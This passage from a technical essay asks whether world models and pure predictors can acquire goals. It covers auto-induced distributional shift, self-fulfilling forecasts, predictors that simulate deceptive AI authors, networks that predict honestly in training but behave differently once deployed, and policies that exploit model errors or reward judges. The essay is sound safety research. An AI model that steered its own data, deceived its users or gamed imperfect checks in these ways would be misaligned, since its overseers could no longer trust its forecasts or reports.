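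The same method would work with any score, whether it rewards accuracy or success. Suppose a developer gives one point for each video in which the robot completes its task and applies a penalty of weight 0.5 for departing from the original forecasts. If the robot really succeeds 10% of the time, the best model under this objective shows success 45% of the time, by a formula like the one for the optimistic models discussed earlier. Telling whether finetuning has brought goals into a video model therefore requires knowing what the score measured.

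### Predicting and acting in one network

World action models predict video and choose actions in a single network. World Labs classes them as planners and reports that several robotics laboratories have built them by training an existing video generator to output actions as well. This approach is attractive because a network that can generate video of a hand lifting a cup already encodes much of the information needed to lift one.

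Such a model learns the joint probability of an action and its result, given the scene and a goal $g$. There are two ways to break this down:

$$p(a,x'\mid x,g)=\pi(a\mid x,g)\,p(x'\mid x,a)=p(x'\mid x,g)\,p(a\mid x,x',g).$$

In the middle expression, the model chooses an action and then predicts its result, so the goal affects the prediction only through the action, as in Dreamer 4. In the expression on the right, the model first predicts what will happen given the goal, then infers which action would produce that outcome. A corridor model with the instruction "get the prize" would predict the counter on square 4 and then output "right".

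The order matters a great deal for real models, though not for a perfectly trained one, because a video generated from the goal is as much a plan as a forecast. If most of the training videos show people succeeding, the model may generate a video of the counter passing through a locked door, which no action can bring about. An outside planner couldn't rely on such videos to find out whether a plan would fail.

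Dreamer 4 after its second phase fits the description of a world action model, although its developers don't use the term. Hafner and colleagues compared it with an agent that learned to imitate players from scratch, and gave neither a task. The agent built on the video model made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of games, compared with 8.8% for the other agent, and a furnace in 28.0%, compared with 4.0%.

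When given tasks as input, the agent built on the video model was also faster. It took an average of 17.0 minutes to make an iron pickaxe when it succeeded, compared with 29.1 minutes for the agent trained from scratch. The 29.1-minute average is shaky because that agent rarely succeeded.

These gains don't show that both jobs have to share weights, because none of the agents used a video model frozen at the end of phase one.

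NVIDIA describes Cosmos 3 as having two connected parts, a reasoner and a generator. According to IT-Online, the reasoner works out how objects move and interact, and the generator then produces both the video and the actions. This division does not separate prediction from action. Developers could use the released model as a robot policy without further training, but it has already learned from recorded actions.

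World Labs expects this to continue, and describes a single model that renders, simulates and plans as the "logical endpoint" of current research. It argues that all three tasks draw on largely the same knowledge. If that is right, then to keep a predictor separate from an agent, developers will have to train some of the same knowledge twice or freeze it before adding the agent, and they will need a reason to do either.

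## Arguments about whether a pure predictor can acquire goals

The main reason to expect a pure predictor to stay free of goals is that a network trained to predict fixed records gets no reward for changing the world. The argument is weaker if the network's forecasts affect its later training, if its data contains other agents, or if it has to choose what to learn about. Dreamer meets some of these conditions, so researchers could test parts of the dispute now.

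### Why fixed records don't reward influence

Let $\ell(\theta,x)$ be the loss that a network with weights $\theta$ receives when the outcome is $x$. If the outcomes come from a stored dataset $\mathcal D$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(\theta,x)]=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,x)].$$

The only way to lower this loss is to make better forecasts of things that have already happened. Now suppose the forecasts influence the outcomes, so that their distribution $p_\theta$ depends on the weights. The full gradient has an extra term:

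$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}[\ell(\theta,x)]=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,x)]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}[\ell(\theta,x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)].$$

Following the extra term would make easily predicted outcomes more likely, so the term rewards the network for influencing outcomes. Ordinary training leaves it out because the program treats stored outcomes as constants. A network that learns from Mira's saved games is not rewarded for a forecast that would have led her to go left, since she has already moved.

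This removes one reason to steer, but steering is still possible. Two networks that make the same forecasts on the records have the same loss, even if they would behave differently once people read their forecasts.

The objections below depend on three facts about a system's training:

| Question | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4, video pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model's forecasts affect its later training data? | Yes: the actor practises on them, then gathers the data | No: the recordings are fixed |
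| Does the loss credit the model for that effect? | No | No |
| Does the data contain other agents? | In some games, mostly simple scripted characters | Yes: human players, though the model usually receives their actions |

### Two plans that rely on this argument

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis plans to build a standalone world model. A program would search for the shortest way to describe a large dataset in a language people can read, such as Python. That description should define each concept once and reuse it, so that people can work through it step by step, like a textbook. A neural network would be a poor solution because the description would have to include every weight.

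A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes an agent as something with preferences, beliefs, available actions and a procedure for choosing among them. Ruthenis wants to build only the beliefs, but acknowledges that a strong search for a good world model is itself a powerful process, and that its designers would have to keep it from developing goals.

One commenter doubts that such a model could be both powerful and readable, citing Shane Legg's 2006 proof that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replies that people can find what they need in Wikipedia even though it is far too complex to hold in mind. This is a fair answer to the theorem, but nobody has yet built the program that would write such a model.

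Yoshua Bengio's group set out a plan called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its core is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of the training data. If a company states that its product is safe, the dataset would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would use all the evidence to estimate whether the product is safe. The aim is for the Predictor to learn from what people say without learning to talk like them or acquiring goals like theirs.

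*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the plan into a list of requirements. The training target is the probability that follows from a neutral starting assumption and a fixed dataset. No part of training may reward, rank or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Ordinary code around the Predictor determines which questions to ask and which answers to release. This code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it, rather than saying nothing, would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

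Dreamer 4's first phase doesn't meet all these requirements. Its loss contains no reward, but it doesn't separate facts from claims. The system the requirements describe doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-labeling program must achieve but don't provide one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains how someone could still turn such a Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. The goal would come from the person asking, so this would be misuse and wouldn't show that the Predictor had acquired a goal.

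### When forecasts change the later data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their scores by changing their own future data. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the score, and *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training.

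In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. However, forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, forecasting 0 for both gives a total squared error of 2 per round on average. Forecasting just above 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25. Changing the data therefore reduces the total error, but only in later rounds.

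Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent made their forecasts without manipulating the second number. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to manipulate that number. The loss formula had not changed, but copying the best learners rewarded an effect that gradient descent ignores.

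A second test shows that the cause needn't be copying. An agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. An agent trained to care only about the current round should defect. But in three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates what each action earns, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation and looked more profitable than it was.

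Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learns to predict what users will click. Population-based training made it accurate sooner but shifted users' interests faster and further. The team tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its data, another would benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work for the recommender.

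DreamerV3's training has a similar loop. Suppose squares 4 and 5 of the corridor have wallpaper that changes at random. If the world model wrongly forecast that there was no prize to the right, the actor would stay on the left, and the model's later data would be easier to predict. This creates an incentive to mislead the actor, but DreamerV3's loss doesn't encourage the model to do so. The loss compares forecasts with stored outcomes, so forecasting no prize raises the loss whenever the stored data include a visit to the prize.

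As with MuZero, the model can still keep making a false forecast by accident if the actor avoids the states whose data would correct it, but nothing in training favours that.

Researchers could test whether selecting world models for accuracy favours those that steer their actors toward predictable data. They could train a population of DreamerV3 agents in a house with one noisy room, and regularly copy the world models that had the lowest error on data their own actors had just gathered. In a second population, they would choose which models to copy by measuring every model's error on the same fixed recordings. If only the first population learned to keep its actors out of the noisy room, selection would have favoured forecasts for their effects on the actors' behaviour.

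Scientist AI's rules forbid this kind of selection. Developers may compare saved versions of the Predictor only on fixed data, never on their accuracy after release, though they may add later events to the dataset for a future training run. I think the ban on comparing versions by their accuracy after release will be the hardest rule to keep, because it restricts the company's decisions as well as its code. A company that keeps whichever predictor did best with customers is running a slow version of population-based training.

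In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) applied active inference to language models. In this theory from neuroscience, perceiving and acting are both ways of reducing prediction error. For example, a person who expects to be warm can correct the expectation or light a fire. They argued that language models already fit much of this theory but lacked a tight loop between acting and seeing the results. They warned that closing that loop could create a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

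But a loop isn't enough to make a predictor behave this way. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that such an agent represents both its preferences and its beliefs as probability distributions. The agent assumes that its goals have been achieved and works out which actions would most probably have led there. A network trained on accurate records has no such preferences built in. Data filtered for success could supply something close to them, because the network would learn to expect success. A system that then chose actions to match the network's forecasts would be pursuing success.

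DreamerV3 already acts and sees the results, but its actor maximises task reward and is not rewarded for making the world predictable. The curious actors in Keller and colleagues' experiments were rewarded for finding situations that the model predicted badly. A designer could instead build a Dreamer whose actor was rewarded for avoiding surprise. The actor would then have the goal that Kulveit and colleagues describe, while the world model would only measure how well the actor was doing.

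### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can affect its own accuracy even if the predictor never trains on the result. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. Its chance of going up equals the predictor's published forecast when that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give.

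Because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict, a predictor that chose forecasts for their expected score would push the probability of an outcome as far as it could in one direction, which is worse than picking a forecast at random. An accurate forecast of 50% has an average logarithmic loss of 0.69, while an accurate forecast of 25% or 75% has a loss of 0.56.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think a capable predictor might take into account how its own forecasts change outcomes. Its training data contains no cases of this effect, so training neither rewards nor penalises taking it into account, and what the network does after release depends on how it generalises. In their example, a model forecasts that the stock market will fall, people sell because of the forecast, and the market falls. They worry that a predictor choosing among such forecasts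 would favour highly predictable worlds, which might not be good for people.

One proposed solution is to ask for forecasts about an imagined world in which nobody sees the forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking the AI to assume that it doesn't exist or has no effect. Hubinger and colleagues consider a version in which people commit to ignoring the forecast if a certain random number comes up, then ask the AI what would happen in that case. They are pessimistic because other AI systems might guess the forecast and act on it anyway. They prefer to ask about worlds with no powerful AI.

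Bengio and colleagues instead treat publishing a forecast as an action. The surrounding code evaluates what would happen if it published 30%, 50% or 70%, and looks for a forecast that would be accurate once published. If several qualify, it chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. People can inspect this rule, but somebody has to decide which future is better, so the complete system is no longer neutral even if the Predictor is.

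They also propose a mathematical test of neutrality. If two futures are mirror images and equally likely beforehand, training must treat a predictor that favours one the same as a predictor that favours the other. In the example, a predictor that satisfied this symmetry itself couldn't hold the number near 10. It would have to push the number up from 5 and down from 15, but a symmetric predictor that pushes up from 5 must also push down from −5, away from 10. It could still hold the number near 0, because pushing towards 0 from both sides looks the same in a mirror. The test therefore excludes many kinds of steering, but not all.

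Dreamer's world models mostly avoid self-fulfilling forecasts because they receive the action as an input. A forecast can change which action the actor chooses, but not what that action leads to. For example, moving right from square 3 leads to square 4 whatever the model predicted. Self-fulfilling forecasts become possible if someone else in the environment can read them, or if the model has to forecast the choices of a person who will see the forecast.

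Researchers could make forecasts affect outcomes in a small Dreamer environment by letting a second player see the world model's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Researchers could learn from such a test how today's networks generalise, but they would learn less about a network that could work out for itself that people were reading its forecasts.

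### Agents inside the forecasts

A predictor of human affairs has to predict agents, and some of those agents may be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about forecasts of other AI systems. They asked a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to write an article called "The future of AI". The article ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it. OpenAI had tuned that model to follow instructions, which may have affected the result. But as AI-written text becomes more common, a good predictor should predict it more often.

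The risk grows when people ask for work that humans rarely produce. Suppose a predictor starts with a 1% probability that an AI wrote a given document. If 1 in 10 human documents and 1 in 2 AI documents contain a competent proof, such a proof raises that probability to about 5%. If 1 in 100,000 human documents and 1 in 100 AI documents contain a brilliant proof, such a proof raises it from 1% to about 91%. A predictor asked to complete a brilliant document would therefore mostly be predicting what an AI would write. If it predicts that powerful AIs will be deceptive, its best forecast could be a deceptive document.

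A predictor can give a deceptive answer without having a goal of its own if it simulates an agent that has one. That agent's aims shape only the one answer, and a different question would lead the predictor to simulate a different agent. A predictor that had acquired a goal would pursue the same end across unrelated questions. Researchers can measure this difference, but a user who acts on the deceptive answer can be harmed in either case.

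Ruthenis's first response is to leave agents out of the data. A model of biology might be enough to develop medical treatments without representing people's plans. Ruthenis also argues that an agent escaping from a simulation would be a modelling error, so a process good enough to find other errors should find that one too. Finally, a good world model needn't simulate every agent in detail, since it can often predict the overall result directly, as a mathematician can use a formula for an infinite sum instead of adding up the terms.

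The commenter who raised the objection wasn't persuaded. Agents have influenced almost every observation people record, partly by choosing what to observe, so removing all trace of agents might make the model unreliable. An accurate model of people who suspect they are in a simulation would also include their attempts to influence whoever is running it. I find the reply about biology convincing for narrow tools, but it doesn't help with a general predictor, and the proposal to attach human values to a predictor needs a model that represents people.

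Simulated agents that try to manipulate the people reading a predictor's forecasts are a concern only for predictors far more capable than DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4. In most of DreamerV3's games, the other agents are too simple to try this. The ghosts in Ms. Pacman, for example, don't plan to deceive anyone who forecasts their positions. Dreamer 4 learned from human players who had real aims, but they weren't trying to influence a world model. Researchers could use Dreamer 4 to test whether one group's simulated aims affect its forecasts for another group. They could train it on unlabelled video of two groups, one that always builds houses and one that always digs, and check whether the builders' habits appear in forecasts for the diggers.

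### Predicting well for another reason

A network with a goal other than prediction could predict accurately during training because that served its goal, then behave differently once people relied on it. Its training loss could be as low as a pure predictor's. Hubinger and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think it is less likely for prediction than for other training objectives.

Their main argument is that prediction is a simple goal, because a network that already has a good model of the world needs very little extra to aim at predicting it. Satisfying human preferences is much harder to specify, even for a network that understands people well, so training for it is more likely to produce some simpler goal instead. Prediction also doesn't directly reward a network for caring about the distant future, and knowing that it is an AI in training helps it only a little with most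 forecasts.

The simplicity argument is incomplete because the network also has to learn what it is predicting, for example text that certain websites published between certain dates. Many rules fit the training data equally well but differ on new data. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a deceptive network might be one of the simplest ways to fit the data, because it could infer what its developers wanted instead of storing a rule for it.

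They also point out that a network needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people who plan. Further training, especially reinforcement learning, might then repurpose that machinery to serve a goal of the network's own. The first step is plausible because the chess network learned to look ahead by predicting moves that a search had chosen.

Bengio and colleagues try to limit this risk with a theorem. They call a Predictor dangerous if its released answers would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit, even with the safety check in place. Their bound is

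$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest dangerous share among randomly initialised Predictors with about the same loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

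The theorem follows easily from these definitions, so the dispute is about the two numbers. To show why $R_{\text{shell}}$ might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the safety of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to miss the danger 100 times for each user. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

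They present this only as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. If the mistakes aren't independent, the number means little, because a network with one hidden aim could make all 10,000 for the same reason, just as a two-headed coin comes up heads every time.

Bengio and colleagues make a better case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, because it rests on the absence of any reward for causing harm. Still, training often makes rare properties common when they help with prediction. For example, training produced a chess network that looks ahead, although hardly any randomly initialised chess network does. If planning machinery comes with good prediction and is easy to redirect, training could make dangerous Predictors more common without rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

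Researchers could try to disprove an estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by looking for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Small Dreamer models would suit a first attempt, because researchers could train hundreds of them and count how many consistently understate one hazard in a way that leads a planner into it. Finding many would count against the theorem's assumptions, but finding none would prove little about larger networks. The models also contain no information about AI training, so they can't be used to test whether a network that understood its own situation would pretend to be an honest predictor.

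### Choosing what to learn and think about

Steven Byrnes argues, in a comment on *Research Agenda*, that developing a really good world model requires agency. There is effectively no end to the facts one could learn. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could discover things about them that no one has ever known, such as whether the wrinkles in wool depend on what the sheep ate. There are even more possible inventions. On this view, only a system that wants something can tell which of these facts are worth finding out.

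This is the converse of the theorem in *General agents need world models*, which doesn't support it.

Ruthenis replies that people can do the choosing by assembling data about the subject they care about, and that a world model can store general parts to combine when someone asks. People, for example, can imagine a triangular lightbulb without having stored the idea in advance. Scientist AI similarly leaves searches, experiments and other tools to the surrounding code. Bengio and colleagues allow a trained component to choose which tools to use, but only if its training rewards it for making the Predictor more accurate, not for its effects on the world. They warn that their safety argument would not apply if the Predictor itself were trained on the results of its own actions.

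The exploration experiments by Keller and colleagues partly support both sides. The choice of what to explore mattered a great deal, as Byrnes would expect. But a separate actor made that choice, and no gradients from its reward reached the world model. Developers can therefore put at least the goal of exploring in a different network, although that goal still determines what the world model learns about.

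Byrnes's argument also applies to a predictor's own thinking, where it is harder to answer. DreamerV3 does about the same amount of computation for every forecast, so it doesn't have to choose what to think about. A system that forecasts the outcome of a ten-year research programme would have to decide which ideas to pursue. MuZero makes similar decisions when it chooses which futures to examine, using policy and value estimates learned from reward. Hubinger and colleagues say that a safe predictor must, among other things, manage its own thinking in the right way.

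A predictor can choose what to think about without choosing outcomes in the world. *Self-supervised learning and AGI safety* expects future predictors to search constantly. Asked to complete "The proof of this theorem is", such a system might spend a long time trying out mathematical ideas. The paper argues that this kind of search is no more dangerous in itself than a program that searches a document for a word.

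Whether a pure predictor acquires goals depends largely on how training rewards its search for answers. If training rewards a line of reasoning only for improving the answer to the current question, and checks that answer against a fixed record, the system can earn more reward only by reasoning better. If the reward also depends on later questions, the system could also earn more by making those questions easier or by acquiring more computing power.

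Researchers could study a small version of this by using reinforcement learning to train a video model that chooses where to point the camera in the first frame and then predicts the rest of the clip. If the model receives one score for the whole clip, it might learn to point the camera at a blank wall, which is easy to predict. If it is rewarded separately for each frame, with no credit for later frames, training should not encourage this.

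## What this means for designs that keep prediction and goals apart

Developers have five main methods to keep reward from shaping a world model. Each blocks only some of the ways reward can influence the model, and some make the agent perform much worse. Even complete isolation wouldn't make the agent safe, because its policy can still exploit errors in a goal-free model or pursue a wrong goal itself.

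### Five measures and what they cost

Two robotics projects from February 2026 add to the evidence on the drawbacks of separation. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) both took a robot policy trained by imitation and improved it by reinforcement learning inside a video world model. *WoVR* used a separate network to judge whether the imagined robot had succeeded, while *World-VLA-Loop* built the judge into the world model and trained the two together.

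| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves open | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradients on the reward and value heads | Gradient route | Data, input and selection routes | About a fifth of the score for Dreamer-CDP on Crafter; 10 to 24 points of forecast accuracy for Liu and colleagues |
| Freezing the world model before policy training | Gradient and data routes from then on | Earlier influences, input and selection routes | Small for Dreamer 4; 5 points of task success for Jiang and colleagues |
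| One-way attention | Input route | Gradient, data and selection routes | Hafner and colleagues give no figure |
| Unfiltered data for the dynamics loss | Success filtering, one part of the data route | The choice of which situations to enter; all other routes | Possibly none: forecasts improved when Liu and colleagues included failures |
| Reward-free exploration | Task reward's influence on data collection | The exploration bonus; all other routes | None on many simulated bodies, about half the score on Craftax |

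The second cost in the first row comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues trained their video generator with and without a reward head. The head's error joins the video loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{video}}+\lambda\sum_t(\hat r_t-r_t)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is 1 if the robot has succeeded and 0 if it hasn't, $\hat r_t$ is the head's estimate, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They gave the model real action sequences and checked whether each generated video ended in the right outcome. With the head, it did so in 92%, 90% and 90% of cases on three tasks. Without it, the figures were 68%, 70% and 80%. A stop-gradient would probably cost as much, since the generator would again learn nothing from reward. Each figure comes from about 50 samples, so the smallest gap could be luck.

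Liu and colleagues found that video models often show a robot succeeding when a small error in its actions should have made it fail. Reward labels helped their model distinguish success from failure, which made its forecasts more accurate. Blocking reward gradients could therefore leave a model more likely to predict success when the robot would fail.

Removing the near-misses from the training data reduced accuracy even more, to 60%, 66% and 54%. Developers therefore have a good engineering reason to keep failures in the data. But Liu and colleagues collected roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for each new task, whatever the policy's real success rate, so the data wasn't strictly unfiltered. When outcomes are partly random, this balancing can distort the probabilities a model learns, much as filtering for successes does.

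The last row shows the combined performance loss from two measures, because Keller and colleagues also blocked reward gradients. Their zero-shot results are therefore the best available estimate of how much nearly full isolation reduces performance.

None of the five measures closes the selection route. To close it, developers would have to choose between models by how accurately they predict fixed recordings, as the Scientist AI plan requires. This could also reduce performance, since Lambert and co-workers found that the more accurate model often doesn't earn more reward.

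### Why separation erodes

Training everything together usually gives slightly better scores. Hafner and colleagues turned down the small gain from unfreezing Dreamer 4's transformer because it needed more computation, but a developer with cheaper computing might accept it. The gain was larger for Liu and colleagues, whose built-in judge was right about success in 88%, 90% and 94% of cases on the same three tasks. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model given the same videos, was right in 84%, 58% and 84%. Extra training might have improved Qwen3-VL, but would also have made the system more complicated.

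A frozen model also becomes less reliable as the policy improves, because the new policy reaches states that the earlier policy rarely visited, and the model has little data about them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, an October 2026 survey, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in these states.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on two groups of tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the average success rate after training in each world model.

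| Recordings used to train the world model | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, then 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 recordings of the old policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 recordings of the improved policy added 6.7. Few robotics teams would give up that gain to keep the data route closed. Refreshing the model this way needn't open the gradient route. Jiang and colleagues trained their world model only to predict video, both before and after the refresh. If teams also keep recordings of failures, the new data shouldn't make the model optimistic.

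Some developers train the video model itself on task reward. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) treats each step of cleaning up a noisy video as an action and rewards the model for the finished result. It reports that some videos score highly without showing the task done properly. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a video model had to show an agent solving a maze, and a vision-language model judged the result. The video model learned to show the agent moving confidently along plausible but wrong paths. A planner that used such videos as forecasts would be relying on a network trained to make them look successful.

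Developers add to this pressure when they choose designs. If merging two parts raises the agent's score, they will probably start the next project from the merged design.

### How a policy exploits a model without goals

The best-known example is a controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained to play a version of the shooting game Doom, described in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

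Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress the frames, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The prediction of death was the model's only information about the score. A tiny controller then learned to play entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary method that tries many variants and moves towards the best.

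In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that worked only in the model, not in the real game. In some of the model's games, it moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move to make the fireball disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model's forecasts more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested each one in the real game, where random play scores 210. The scores are averages.

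| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly inside the model but no better than random play in the actual game. According to a longer version of the paper, the model's monsters never fired at 0.10, whatever the player did, so that controller didn't need to find a trick and never learned to dodge. The disappearing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation. More randomness makes such tricks less reliable, but too much makes the game too hard to learn.

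Selecting the highest-scoring controllers was enough to find the world model's mistakes, even though the model didn't steer the controller towards them. The controller could also read the model's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. Hiding that memory might make exploitation harder, but it would also hurt the controller's performance. In a separate car-racing game, a controller that could read the memory scored 906, and one that couldn't scored 632.

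The same thing happens with modern video models. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, success inside the first world model kept rising while success in the real environment lagged. Liu and colleagues trained a robot to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the robot moved in front of the cube instead, because the model was inaccurate about that kind of movement. They corrected the problem by adding recordings of the new behaviour and training again.

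### How accurate is accurate enough?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives exploitation a precise definition. A model $\hat M$ is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_M(\pi)>J_M(\pi')\quad\text{but}\quad J_{\hat M}(\pi')>J_{\hat M}(\pi).$$

$J_M$ and $J_{\hat M}$ are the expected returns in reality and in the model. They can differ, as in the earlier choice between a safe action worth 3 and a risky one worth 1.8, where the risky action is worth 5 in the optimistic model.

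The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, such a pair exists whenever the model's ranking of policies differs at all from the true one, unless all policies score the same in reality or in the model. The result covers any set of policies that includes all small variations on some policy, so restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out such a pair.

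This sounds worse than it is. The theorem says that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but the difference in value may be tiny and training may never find it. A second theorem gives conditions that rule out large mistakes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes for any state and action. The model and reality can't disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides if

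$$\frac1{1-\gamma}\le\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. With the corridor's discount of 0.9, it is 10, and ruling out disagreements larger than a tenth of the maximum score requires $\delta$ to be at most about 0.012. Dreamer 4 uses a discount of 0.997, which makes the left side about 333 and lowers the limit on $\delta$ to about 0.0003. Minecraft is far too complex for anyone to check that a model meets this limit everywhere, so the theorem is mainly an argument for planning over short periods.

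*Dream-MPC* (2026) fits that advice. Its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. When the task was to swing up a jointed pendulum, its predicted returns stayed close to the actual returns. The paper suggests that the short horizon is a likely reason and that replanning may also have helped.

### Penalising uncertainty

Developers can also discourage a policy from going where the model is unreliable. A common method trains several models and subtracts a penalty when they disagree:

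$$\tilde r=r-\lambda u,$$

where $u$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the risky action appears to be worth 5, the disagreement is 3 and $\lambda$ is 1, the action counts as 2 and the planner chooses the safe one.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested several penalties on a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward inside the model but spent more time in uncertain states. Larger penalties narrowed the gap between this imagined reward and the actual reward, but they also lowered the imagined reward. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a separate network to detect when a video model's forecasts have become unrealistic, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

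Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all share. If every model learned from the same success-filtered recordings, they would all estimate the risky action's value at about 5, and the penalty for disagreement would be almost zero. These methods therefore work best alongside unfiltered data.

### A wrong goal outside the predictor

A perfect world model wouldn't correct a wrong goal in the policy. Suppose a policy trains only in corridors with a coin on the left and the prize on the right, and learns "go right" instead of "get the prize". If the coin and the prize change places, the policy will walk to the coin even though the world model correctly predicts that the coin is there.

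The reward model can be wrong too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged a robot's attempts at an assembly task. It often reported success too early, so the policy earned more and more predicted reward without ever completing the task.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a reward model's errors average out to zero, one standard training method still moves the policy in the right direction on average. More imagined games reduce the noise these errors add, but they won't remove a consistent mistake, such as rewarding an unfinished assembly.

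An accurate predictor can help protect a goal, which is one of the better arguments for keeping the two separate. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an agent that checks new experience before learning from it. The agent forecasts the policies it would have with and without that experience, then compares them using its current values. In one test, the agent has to water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. The check prevented this only when the agent had a world model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition. If the model had learned to treat the illusion as real, the check would have allowed the agent to use the bucket.

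### Would the right concepts still be there?

Attaching a goal afterwards requires a model that already represents whatever the new goal is about. Training on value alone gives little assurance that the model will. A value-equivalent model can fail to distinguish two rooms that had the same value under the old goal, and MuDreamer's latent states left out the cars in the background. Similarly, training a network only on the results of Go games gives it no incentive to represent what people care about.

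Reward can help a model represent the things its task depends on. It helped Ma and colleagues' model track a lever and Liu and colleagues' model distinguish a near-miss from a success. Pure prediction can also miss important details, as when Ha and Schmidhuber's frame compressor failed to get the number of monsters right. For a goal as broad as human flourishing, though, prediction on varied data looks like the better foundation, because designers can't list in advance everything the goal will depend on.

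Researchers could use Dreamer 4 to test whether later reward training removes useful concepts. They could save the transformer after video pretraining and again after agent finetuning, freeze both copies, and attach to each a goal unrelated to any of the 20 training tasks, such as leading animals into a pen. If the later copy supported the new goal less well, finetuning would have removed something the goal needed. The difference may be small, because Hafner and colleagues kept training on video throughout.

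### Separate modules or one network

Engineers have good reasons to merge prediction and control. In self-driving cars, Wei and colleagues note, one team may develop the program that forecasts traffic and another the program that steers. Each program can pass its own tests, but the two can still fail when they run together. Wei and colleagues also suggest that training a model with its use in mind could reduce the need for uncertainty penalties. World action models already combine prediction and control in a single network.

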